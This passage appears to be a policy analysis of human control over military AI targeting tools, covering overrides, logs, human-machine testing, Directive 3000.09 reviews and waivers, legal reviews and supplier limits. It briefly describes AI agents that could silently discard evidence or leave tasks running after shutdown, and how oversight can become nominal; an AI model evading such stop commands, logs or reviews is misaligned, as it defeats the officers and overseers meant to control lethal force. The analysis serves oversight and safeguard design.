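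Another approach is to monitor results. The Center for War Studies includes "real-time battlefield assessment to detect errors" among the safeguards for use. If crews on the ground found that eight of the last ten "launchers" were trucks, the software could lower its estimates and warn everyone who uses it. Monitoring results can reveal a gradual decline in performance that no single image would show. But a force may learn slowly, or never, what it hit, particularly behind enemy lines.

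A warning is more useful if it is tied to a specific response. If the software only displays "low image quality", a hurried officer has to work out what to do. The software could instead lock the approval button until information from a second source arrives. The lock protects against haste but can delay a justified attack, so commanders will probably want a way to override it.

### Override and deactivation

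An override takes a person's command and makes the system stop, hold or hand over control. Directive 3000.09 sets a demanding standard for weapons that a person supervises. The Department of Defense defines them as weapons whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has malfunctioned. A button meets that standard only if there is enough time to use it:

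time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time for the weapon to respond < time left before impact

Suppose a munition displays its chosen target 12 seconds before impact. The operator takes 4 seconds to notice a problem and 5 to decide, the signal takes 1 second, and the weapon needs 3 to turn away. This takes 13 seconds in total, so the override fails even though every component works. Showing the operator more evidence, even if it is useful, adds to the delay if it takes longer to read. The operator also needs a reason to override, and a display that relies on the same faulty sensor as the weapon may not give them one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which a system picks a target from faulty sensor data and the operator cannot override it in time.

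Designers can give operators more time by making the weapon show its choice earlier, slowing the stream of recommendations or building in a pause before firing. Any pause adds risk when missiles are approaching a ship. In other situations, saving a few seconds often matters much less, and designers should have to show why the attack cannot wait.

The system's default when the operator does nothing also matters. A distracted or overloaded operator delays a strike if the system requires consent, but lets it go ahead if the system only allows a veto. Forces sometimes need the veto design to defend against fast attacks, but using it to clear a backlog of targets would make inattention count as approval.

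Stopping a remote weapon also requires a communication link. When jamming cuts the link, the weapon can abort or continue under its existing instructions. An enemy with a jammer can defeat a weapon that always aborts, but its operators cannot stop one that continues. The Department of Defense directive lists jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure and requires designers to minimise the consequences, but it sets no separate rule for a lost link. The rule about ending an attack or asking the operator does not always apply, because a weapon can lose contact while still inside its permitted area and time.

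If a weapon loses its link to the crew, a reasonable middle course is to let it continue only briefly, and only against a target that a person has already chosen, then abort. An anti-radar weapon over open sea could have more freedom than one over a town. The crew needs to know before launch what the weapon is designed to do if the link is lost, since they cannot change it after that.

The link is also a security risk, because an enemy who can imitate the stop command can disarm the weapon. The directive therefore requires protection against interference by unauthorised people. Stronger checks on the sender may slow the command or reject a genuine one, so testers need to time the override with these checks in place.

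Decision-support software is easier to refuse because the officer can reject its recommendation. But a rejected target may return to the list after the next update, or another unit may receive it without the officer's objection. To be effective, a rejection has to stay attached to the target and reach everyone who could approve that target. Procedures determine who must use an override and when.

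### Logs and black boxes

Logs store sensor data, recommendations and people's responses, with the time of each. A black box preserves similar information for investigators after an accident or malfunction. The Center for War Studies suggests that the black box could be a network connection to remote storage instead of a physical device. This would keep the record from being lost when a munition explodes, but jamming could interrupt the connection at the moment investigators most want to examine.

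The Department of Defense recommends building "cognitive instrumentation" into autonomous systems. These tools record a system's sensor readings, its internal model of its surroundings and how it reached its decision, which may not be clear from its outputs alone. Testers can use the records to tell whether a failure came from a coding error, a weak algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. The department acknowledges that the volume of data can be overwhelming and that AI components may remain hard to understand even with these tools.

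Nominal approval is a sign-off by someone without the time, information or freedom to refuse. A log can expose it only if it covers the officer as well as the system. It should record what was on the screen, how long it was there, whether the officer opened the supporting evidence and how often that officer refuses.

Coded limits can prevent a strike without anyone's involvement, and interfaces, warnings and overrides can help a person prevent one. Logs and black boxes record a strike without changing it, but they can affect later strikes if someone reads them and fixes the software or retrains the crew. Officers may also take more care if they expect a review. Engineers can make a log a safeguard at the point of decision by connecting it to a live alert. For example, software that detects 30 approvals in a row at four seconds each could pause the queue and call a supervisor.

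The wording of Directive 3000.09 has moved slightly towards helping users while they operate the system. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required "traceable feedback on system status", while the 2023 version requires "transparent" feedback. The 2023 glossary defines neither word, so it is uncertain whether the drafters intended a practical difference.

### Testing the system and the person together

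Militaries group testing, evaluation, verification and validation together. Testing means running the system and measuring what happens, and evaluation means judging the results. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. A recogniser that finds 95% of launchers may pass verification because the contract asked for 95%. It could still fail validation if officers using it in woodland keep approving attacks on fuel trucks.

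The 2023 directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Test teams can alter sensor readings, cut the network or insert software faults to see whether the system fails safely. The Department of Defense also describes task-based certification, under which a system earns approval for one task at a time. For example, testers might approve a recogniser for open desert in daylight but not for woodland. Engineers can then build that boundary into the system's coded limits and warnings.

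Browne and Bailey argue that existing measures of readiness suit hardware better than AI. The Pentagon's Technology Readiness Levels run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operations. An AI model can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on data that differs from its training data. They propose five further criteria: whether the system follows its commanders' intentions, whether evidence justifies confidence in it, how the force oversees it, whether its data are suitable, and whether its users are ready.

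They expect some systems to need thousands of simulated missions, and simple statistics suggest why. To have 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, since a system that failed once in 1,000 uses would have only about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing them all. Those trials must also resemble real use, because 3,000 successes in clear weather provide little information about how the system performs in fog.

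Even a well-tested machine can perform badly with its users. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has focused on the technical product and neglected how it fits with its operators. Consider two hypothetical units that receive the same 590 alerts, of which 95 are right and 495 wrong:

| | Careful unit | Hurried unit |
|---|---|---|
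| Right alerts approved | 85 | 95 |
| Wrong alerts approved | 55 | 396 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 39% | 81% |

The recogniser is equally accurate in both units, so a test of the software alone would not reveal the difference. The hurried unit also finds ten more launchers, so a commander who counts only launchers found would rank it higher. Improving the software might help less than engineers expect. Suppose a better recogniser produced only 99 wrong alerts, but the careful officers came to trust it so much that they rejected just 19 of them. They would then approve 80 wrong targets, up from 55 when the software was worse and they checked its work.

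A joint test therefore has to measure how many wrong recommendations reviewers reject, how many right ones they accept, and how long they take. It should also measure whether a refusal stops the attack in time. One method is a seeded-error test, in which testers plant wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch. The Center for War Studies likewise wants tests to cover "how well human users can understand and interact with" a system, and says testers might combine this work with legal reviews of new weapons.

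The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) names human-machine teaming and calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's real reliability, as critical areas for testing. But in its autonomous systems guidebook from the same year, the department admits that its models and measures for such teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature". The guidebook also excludes decision aids that do not act physically, so it would not cover the software recommending the vehicle under the trees.

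Joint tests cost more than running images through a recogniser, and the results apply to particular people with a particular workload. Participants also know that they are being tested and that nobody will die if they are wrong. A crew that catches 90% of planted errors after a night's sleep may catch far fewer in the third week of a war. Testers can include fatigue and time pressure, but they cannot fully reproduce combat. A good result therefore supports only limited confidence in a system, although a bad one is a strong reason to hold it back.

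### Updates, continued learning and agents

An update can make earlier test results out of date. If engineers retrain the recogniser on new pictures, the estimate that one alert in six is right may no longer apply, and officers who learned to watch for fuel trucks may not expect its new mistakes. The log has to record which software version produced each recommendation, or investigators may examine the wrong one. Browne and Bailey warn that a system that was ready at deployment may not stay ready, and they recommend version control and a fallback in case it doesn't work as intended.

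A Department of Defense directive requires testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. A new operating state, such as a mode in which the weapon searches without a communications link, calls for additional tests. Changes to how a system moves between states may require a new test of the whole system. But the directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram AI rapidly with new data and quickly correct unintended behaviour. If an enemy changes the camouflage on its launchers, there is pressure to release an update at once, but a full retest might take weeks. Automated tests reduce the delay, but it is much easier to automate tests of the software than tests of how a crew will respond to it.

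Systems that retrain during deployment change without an engineer's update. The Center for War Studies distinguishes this online learning from offline learning, which ends before deployment, and expects online systems to behave less predictably. It recommends closer monitoring and extra reviews before and after deployment. A safer design would collect data during operations but keep the recogniser fixed until testers have approved a new version. The force would adapt more slowly, but the officer would use tested software. Coded limits should stay outside the part that learns, so new data cannot widen the permitted area.

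AI agents cause a different problem because they carry out a series of steps without direct human guidance. An officer might ask an agent to find launchers in a valley and prepare a strike. The agent could move a drone, search intelligence files, discard some vehicles and choose a weapon before it presents one option for approval. The officer sees the last step and perhaps a summary of the others. If each of 20 steps had a 98% chance of being right, and errors were independent and uncorrected, all 20 would be right only about 67% of the time. The officer could see good evidence for the final recommendation and still not know that the agent had discarded a more important report at step three.

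The Center for War Studies mentions agents only as a development that will probably require changes to its practices. The existing measures suggest what some of those changes could be:

- Coded limits have to cover actions as well as places and times. An agent might be free to search files but unable to redirect a drone or send an order to a gun crew.
- The interface has to show the alternatives that the agent rejected and the assumptions on which the result depends.
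- A stop command has to reach tasks that the agent has already passed to other systems. Switching off the agent may leave its drone flying and its request in another unit's queue.
- The log has to be somewhere the agent cannot alter it.

Engineers can also require approval before any step that is difficult to reverse. With only one approval at the end, the officer has little chance to influence how the agent reached its result. Requiring approval for all 20 steps would produce another long queue, and the officer may start approving requests without reading them. Approval is probably most useful before steps that expose people to harm or rule out later choices, such as removing a vehicle from the no-strike list or assigning a weapon to it.

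## Policy measures that set limits and assign approval

An official who approves a weapon will probably never see the situations in which it is used, so other people have to convey the decision to the officer who does. Engineers code its limits into the software, trainers build courses around it, and each level of command restates it in orders. The crew may never read the approval itself. A rule that restricts software to open desert, for example, can prevent its use in woodland only if the software enforces the rule or someone has told the crew about it.

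### One munition under Directive 3000.09

Suppose the US Army wants to buy the munition that searches a valley for rocket launchers for two hours. It selects its own target after launch, so it is an autonomous weapon system. The directive requires three senior officials to approve it before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding.

| Stage | Who signs | What they must verify, among other things |
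|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets; test plans exist; lawyers have completed a preliminary review |
| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions; training and interfaces demonstrably support human judgment; someone is monitoring for changes in environment, data and use; the legal review is complete |

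The officials judge mostly plans at the first stage and evidence at the second. The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of how the force acquired it, so the Army could not avoid the second review by sending the munition to a war as a prototype.

After approval, the Army must certify that operators are trained in the system's capabilities and in exercising judgment over force. Operational commanders must use the weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. A modified weapon goes back to the officials for review when its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. If the Army later wanted the weapon to attack fuel trucks or work in woodland, for example, it might need both approvals again. The directive does not say how large a difference is substantial,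 so people could dispute whether any given software update requires new approval.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons adds a review for certain weapons but does not ban them, and the reviewers have discretion to approve them. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, describes a widespread belief, even inside the Pentagon, that the directive is a ban. The directive also does not require a human in the loop, a phrase that never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision.

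### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode.
2. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects.
3. Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again firing only at objects.
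4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some jammers.

A ship's gun that shoots down missiles fits the second exemption. The munition over the valley fits none of them, because it searches for targets instead of defending anything. The Army could still avoid the review by removing the mode that lets the munition choose its own targets, so that a crew had to pick each launcher. This would strengthen human control, but the hardware could stay the same, and a later update could restore the mode. Commanders would need the senior officials' approval to restore that mode or use the weapon in it.

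The organisation that wants the weapon does much of the classifying. It submits the systems that need review, and it can ask a working group of officials from across the department whether a particular system needs one. The directive also calls for written records of why a weapon is exempt. Auditors can see the reasoning in these records only if they have access to them.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who sign at either stage. A waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The directive sets no time limit for a waiver and does not define urgency. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver and to give its reasons, the technology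 involved and the expected duration.

Outsiders cannot tell how often the review has stopped or changed anything. In 2019 a spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. That could mean that no programme had met the criteria, or that any that did had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Keeping a weapon's weaknesses secret is reasonable because an enemy could exploit them, but a yearly count of reviews, refusals and waivers seems less likely to help an enemy.

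### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the presidential memorandum of 5 June that ordered the update, also requires the Pentagon to review the text every year. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public report of a new version, so the January 2023 text remained the latest available.

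The memorandum gives some idea of how the directive might change. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also calls for the revised directive to respect the chain of command. It does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not direct the Pentagon to drop it either. Losing the phrase would matter because a force could monitor a munition and correct its software after a bad strike without anyone having exercised judgment before that strike.

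US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later with concerns about a revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits human judgment. The senator's office asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including how the new text would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive's 2023 revision kept the waivers and left key terms ambiguous. "Appropriate" is the obvious example, since two reviewers could both read the text correctly and still disagree about how the term applies to the same munition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, defended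 this omission in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) by pointing to other policies that govern those capabilities.

The standard has to be flexible because weapons and situations differ, but nobody outside the review can see what the officials accepted as appropriate in any given case.

### Britain, NATO and China

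The Ministry of Defence published Britain's main rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), in November 2024. It applies to defence AI in general, so it covers a targeting tool whether or not anyone calls the tool a weapon. It requires parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks in proportion to the use. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". British officials have the same difficulty with that phrase as American officials have with "appropriate", because someone must still decide what a given context demands.

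NATO adopted six principles for its members' use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles give allies a common vocabulary, which helps when one country's software sends data to another country's guns, but they do not create an alliance-wide authority that can reject a member's weapon. NATO has more direct power over what it buys for itself, such as the version of the Maven intelligence and targeting software it acquired for its operational command in 2025.

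China has made its position known mainly through diplomatic papers. A 2021 paper called for keeping relevant weapons under human control. In 2022 it proposed to the UN expert group that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

- enough lethal force to kill
- no human intervention throughout the task
- no way to terminate the attack once it starts
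- indiscriminate effects
- learning that takes the weapon beyond what people expect

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be prohibited, the prohibition is very narrow, because any munition with a working abort button is exempt. China has not published an internal approval procedure comparable to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot tell who in the Chinese armed forces would approve such a munition, or whether a strict procedure exists in secret.

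Of these policies, the American one is the most specific about who must sign off, and the British one covers more of the software used in a strike. A military could combine the two by adopting the broad British scope and naming the officials who must approve the most dangerous uses.

### From a risk rating to a required intervention

Under a risk framework, reviewers consider what a system could do to people before they consider what kind of product it is. The hypothetical launcher-finding tool, whose labels an officer approves or rejects, can show how such a framework works.

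The first step is to classify the tool's role in the use of force. Its role is direct because a strike follows if one officer accepts its label, even though the tool itself does not fire. Software that schedules truck repairs has a remote role, even if it uses the same AI.

A wrong approval could kill the driver of a fuel truck. For weapon safety, the directive cites Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard. That standard classes any accident that could cause a death as "catastrophic", its worst category.

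Likelihood depends on both the software and its users. In the earlier example, the tool examined 10,000 objects and raised 590 alerts, and a careful unit approved 55 alerts that were wrong. Those 55 are about 9% of alerts or 0.55% of objects. On the standard's example scale, 1 to 10% counts as "probable" and 0.1 to 1% as "occasional". Combined with catastrophic harm, either likelihood gives a "high" risk, the top rating.

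An authority then has to say which ratings it will accept and what each one requires. The ministry in this example might adopt these rules:

| Rating | Required human intervention |
|---|---|
| High | No use for strikes; analysts may use the tool to search footage |
| Serious | A second, independent source and two reviewers, either of whom can halt the strike |
| Medium | One trained reviewer with enough time to examine the evidence |
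| Low | Regular checks of a sample of results |

Under these rules, the tool cannot support strikes yet, so the army adds the independent radar from the earlier example. Both sensors flag about 115 objects, of which about 25 are not launchers. If the reviewers still catch eight of every nine wrong alerts, they approve about three of the 25.

Whether the army may use the tool depends on whether the error rate is calculated per alert or per object. Three wrong approvals in 115 alerts is still about 2.6%, so the risk stays high and the ban stands. The rate per object is about 0.03%, which is "remote" under the standard. A catastrophic but remote accident is rated "serious", so the army may use the tool with two reviewers.

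The per-alert figure is the better guide here because officers act on alerts, not on the thousands of objects the software ignores. The per-object figure also hides the total number of errors. A tool that examines 10,000 objects a day would still produce about three wrong approvals daily. The authority should therefore decide whether to measure errors per alert or per object, and set a limit on total errors, before it sees the test results. Otherwise a programme under pressure can pick whichever measure lets it proceed.

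Under Pentagon acquisition rules, the rank of the person who can accept a safety risk depends on the risk's rating. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a more senior programme executive accepts serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. Lowering a rating by one step can therefore move the decision to someone with a closer interest in delivering the product on time.

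### Calling the tool "support"

Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, a product's label can determine which rules apply before anyone rates its risk. The launcher-finding tool could be treated in any of three ways.

| How the force sets up the tool | Directive's design, testing and training rules | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone software that is not a weapon system | Do not apply | No |
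| Part of a weapon that cues targets for an operator to select | Apply | No |
| Part of a weapon that selects and attacks without an operator choosing the target | Apply | Yes, unless exempt or waived |

In the first two arrangements, the same label can appear on the same screen and an officer can make the same mistake. The first arrangement has fewer requirements because the Department of Defense excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The law of war and other rules on buying and testing software still apply, but the directive's requirement for a readily understandable interface does not. Shanahan's risk tiers have a milder version of this problem. They place decision support tied to combat below medium-risk weapons, although a tool that supplies hundreds of targets could contribute to more deaths than one such weapon.

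CSIS argued in 2026 that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but a careless definition could also cover maps, weather forecasts and fuel planning, all of which influence attacks. Three senior officials could not carefully review every use of AI at the Pentagon. Officials there reported 378 in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

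A narrower test would cover only software for which accepting one wrong output could lead to an attack on the wrong person or object. It would cover the launcher label but usually not a fuel forecast. Requirements for the covered software could then depend on its risk, with only the highest-rated cases going to senior officials. Some cases would still be borderline, such as a program that ranks villages for surveillance and so determines where later targets come from.

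### Legal reviews of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review new weapons. A party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and China are parties. The United States is not, but its policies require legal reviews, and the directive requires them for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

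Lawyers reviewing the munition would ask whether a treaty bans it outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a crew can direct it at a military target where the force expects to use it. The last question depends on test results. If the recogniser works in desert but labels tractors as launchers in farmland, the lawyers can approve the munition with a geographical limit or ask for changes. They cannot determine in advance whether a particular attack will be lawful, because they do not know who will be near the launcher.

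States have not settled whether Article 36 covers a tool that only recommends targets. The argument against is that the software injures nobody and an officer makes the decision, much as with a map. The argument for is that "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and software that determines which vehicles an army attacks affects how that army fights. The treaty has no body that gives binding rulings on this, so each state decides for itself.

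The case for including the tool in a weapon's legal review is stronger when the tool's output leads straight to strikes. Suppose lawyers approve a guided bomb because a trained officer will identify each target, and the army later gives that officer 590 alerts a day from the tool. The lawyers' assumption about identification may no longer hold, even though the bomb has not changed. Reviewing the bomb, the tool and the approval process together would catch this. A substantial update to the tool would then call for another review, as a substantial update to the bomb should.

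Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews or submit them to an inspector. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's concepts and doctrine centre carry out the reviews. Secrecy makes it hard to tell a thorough review from a formality, although a state could publish its method and the number of weapons it has restricted without revealing how the weapons work.

### What a supplier may forbid

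Purchase contracts can turn many of these rules into obligations. A buyer can demand test data, access to logs, a record of each software version, and notice before any update. An army that signs without such terms may find that the supplier owns the information it needs to investigate a strike.

Suppliers can also set terms, which led to a public dispute in 2026. In January the Pentagon adopted a policy that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's measures against the company in February and March, which included labelling it a supply-chain risk, as "unprecedented coercive actions".

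The government bases its case on the chain of command, since elected leaders and the commanders under them, not companies, answer for military operations. The White House memorandum of June says that no commercial entity may be able to prevent troops from using an AI system they depend on, disable it or secretly modify it. It also criticises dependence on single vendors. A supplier that withdrew a service during an operation could endanger people, including civilians whom the software was helping a crew to avoid harming.

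Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. A supplier may know about failures that a buyer has not yet found, and companies ordinarily choose what to sell. "Any lawful use" gives less protection than it appears to, because Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy and the department can rewrite or waive much of it without changing the law.

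Both sides have a serious argument, and they disagree mainly about who should have the power to refuse. A company's limits can disappear if its management changes or a competitor accepts the work, and the company may see little of how a classified unit uses its model. The government's preferred arrangement gives the organisation that wants to use the weapon control over nearly all the limits. Congress could set limits in law that neither a company nor the Pentagon could remove alone. The duty to report waivers is a small example of such a legal limit.

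The June memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit government use, though the memorandum's wording, a "pattern of conduct", is vaguer. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each exception to two presidential advisers.

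A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover the launcher-finding tool, because an officer approves each of its targets. To cover that use, a supplier or buyer would have to write terms about the approval, such as a minimum review time or access to the original footage.

### Checking compliance

Policy measures need someone with access and authority to find out whether people follow them. The evidence and the consequences differ a good deal.

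| Measure | What would show compliance | Who can check | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review or exemption | Signed approvals or a written exemption, with the permitted uses | Pentagon officials, inspectors and congressional auditors | The force must not develop or field the weapon; the directive lists no specific penalty |
| Waiver | The waiver and the notice to Congress | Congressional defence committees | Hearings, new conditions or loss of funding |
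| British AI rules | Risk assessments and a named responsible officer | The ministry and its auditors; Parliament in part | Internal correction or refusal of approval |
| NATO principles | National policies and test records | Mostly each member state | Political pressure; NATO can reject its own purchases |
| Chinese declarations | Published rules or reviews, if China released them | Outsiders have little access | Diplomatic criticism |
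| Risk threshold | The rating, the denominator and proof that the required step works | The accepting authority and independent testers | Suspension or a stricter level of review |
| Legal review | A dated legal opinion tied to a software version and a use | Government lawyers; rarely outsiders | Change, restriction or rejection; possible state responsibility for unlawful use |
| Supplier limit | Contract terms and records of use | The supplier, as far as its access allows, and the buyer | Loss of service, a lawsuit or an ended contract |

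A signed form can satisfy most of the second column, but whether it reflects a real review depends on the people responsible for the review. In the United States, some of the relevant offices are short of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of ten authorised posts as of February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan were unfinished. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), which drew these figures from the GAO audit, reports that the department had aimed to finish 76% of the plan by the end of the 2025 fiscal year and had completed about 55%.

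GAO found that the office tracked finished tasks but had no measures of whether projects were putting responsible AI into practice. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials acknowledged some projects did not always closely follow the guidelines. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address its staffing needs and define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum that is supposed to resolve such problems.

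Independent testing has a similar shortage. The Pentagon cut nearly 100 civilian posts from its operational test office in 2025, and the remaining staff took on more programmes, some outside their expertise, according to another GAO audit covered in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one fast-track purchasing route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Many of those programmes may involve no AI, and the military services also test weapons. But the officials who must sign off before a weapon is fielded depend on test results, and fewer independent testers are now available to warn them that it is not ready.

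## Procedural measures for the people using the system

If testers miss a fault in the launcher-finding tool, its users have to catch it. Most of the procedures they follow are older than AI, and armed forces designed them for a much slower flow of targets.

### From a recommendation to a strike or a refusal

Armed forces use two kinds of targeting, deliberate and dynamic. In deliberate targeting, staff prepare a file on a known target, such as a bridge, and either schedule an attack or keep one ready. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up during the current operation, such as a vehicle under trees. The US Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual for all the American services, divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The work involves roughly five roles, although titles vary and one person may fill several roles.

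| Person | Task | Example of a reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Establishes what the vehicle is and where it is | The footage shows a civilian fuel truck |
| Targeting officer | Compares it with the commander's priorities and the no-strike list, estimates civilian harm and proposes a weapon | The position matches a protected site |
| Legal adviser | Advises whether the attack would be lawful and within the rules of engagement | The expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage |
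| Commander | Approves, refuses or waits | The evidence is too thin |
| Operator | Confirms the vehicle before firing and watches it until impact | A bus has pulled up beside it |

NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine, defines positive identification as reasonable certainty about both function and location. The analyst must therefore establish that the vehicle is a launcher and that it is still under the trees. Under the American manual, the analyst can also class the vehicle as "unknown" and keep looking. Without this option, an analyst who can only accept or reject a label may guess.

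The legal adviser advises the commander, who decides whether to approve the strike. Approval requires what NATO calls target engagement authority, which senior commanders can delegate according to the kind of target, the risk and the expected civilian harm. The person approving a strike may therefore be fairly junior. After approval, the operator still has to watch for changes. The US Department of Defense wants crews to keep identifying the target throughout the engagement in case something happens that should change the decision.

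An approval applies to one target, one weapon and one period of time. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a target that is about to move. The analyst asks the software for new options using only aircraft already in the area, and the software proposes a munition with a larger blast. The commander and the lawyer then have to weigh the risk to civilians again, because the earlier approval was based on a smaller blast.

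The whole sequence can be very short. American doctrine accepts a much shorter approval process when the aircraft that finds a target can also attack it. Software shortens the sequence further. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven users can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available aircraft, order the strike and watch the result on one interface. A Pentagon official said this used to take eight or nine systems. Moving a target between systems was slow, but it probably gave more people a reason to look at the target.

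The software could also give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, said that staff once spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Control could improve if analysts used the time they saved to check targets, but it will not if their commanders use that time to demand more targets.

### Rules of engagement and mission limits

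Checking a target against the rules of engagement is meant to catch unauthorised attacks on real military targets. The vehicle may be a launcher but stand across a border, or belong to a group that the force has orders to leave alone. The targeting officer compares the vehicle's type, place and time with the rules, and the legal adviser checks the doubtful cases.

Some valid targets have special restrictions. For each restriction, NATO requires a statement of how it limits an attack, how long it lasts and who may lift it. If no one were named, a crew in a hurry could keep asking officers until one agreed to lift it.

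This check weakens when officers assume the software has already done it. Suppose headquarters adds a school to the no-strike list in the morning, but the tool still has yesterday's copy. A green tick beside the school then means only that it was not on yesterday's list. In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, proposes that units check such inputs on a schedule and name someone responsible for them at each level of command. Units should also specify who may change no-strike lists or the limits that software takes from the rules of engagement. Ezekannagha thinks the largest legal risk is that a commander will accept a recommendation as if the software had already weighed the civilian harm.

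Shared software makes it harder to know which country's rules apply. In 2026, The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, published a scenario in which an ally's model recommends a target. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander has to ask over the radio whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's. The strike goes well, but the article says the commander was lucky to have improvised the right process.

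The article proposes a script of five questions for the legal officer, including whether the unit can identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI and whether Australian rules permit the strike regardless of the ally's rules. These are good questions, but 30 seconds leaves only six seconds for each. The script can work at that speed only if staff have settled most of the answers before the recommendation arrives.

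### Checking against a source the system did not use

An independent source can reveal an error that does not show in the tool's own evidence. If the tool labelled the vehicle from drone footage, the analyst could ask a patrol to look at it or search for radio signals that a launcher crew would send. The analyst may catch an obvious mistake by watching the same footage again, but will not learn that way that the footage is two hours old.

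Finding an independent source is harder when the software already combines most of what the force knows. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, so an analyst has to know which ones contributed to a label. Other sources only look independent. A marker on another unit's map may seem to confirm the launcher, but that unit may have copied it from the same tool.

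Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the volume of data and the speed of targeting also make it extremely difficult to add unstructured material, such as written reports, by hand. Palantir, which builds Maven, offers AI tools that search this material for signs of civilians. These tools may find a warning that an analyst would have missed, but an analyst who relies on them to check the launcher label is using one program to check another.

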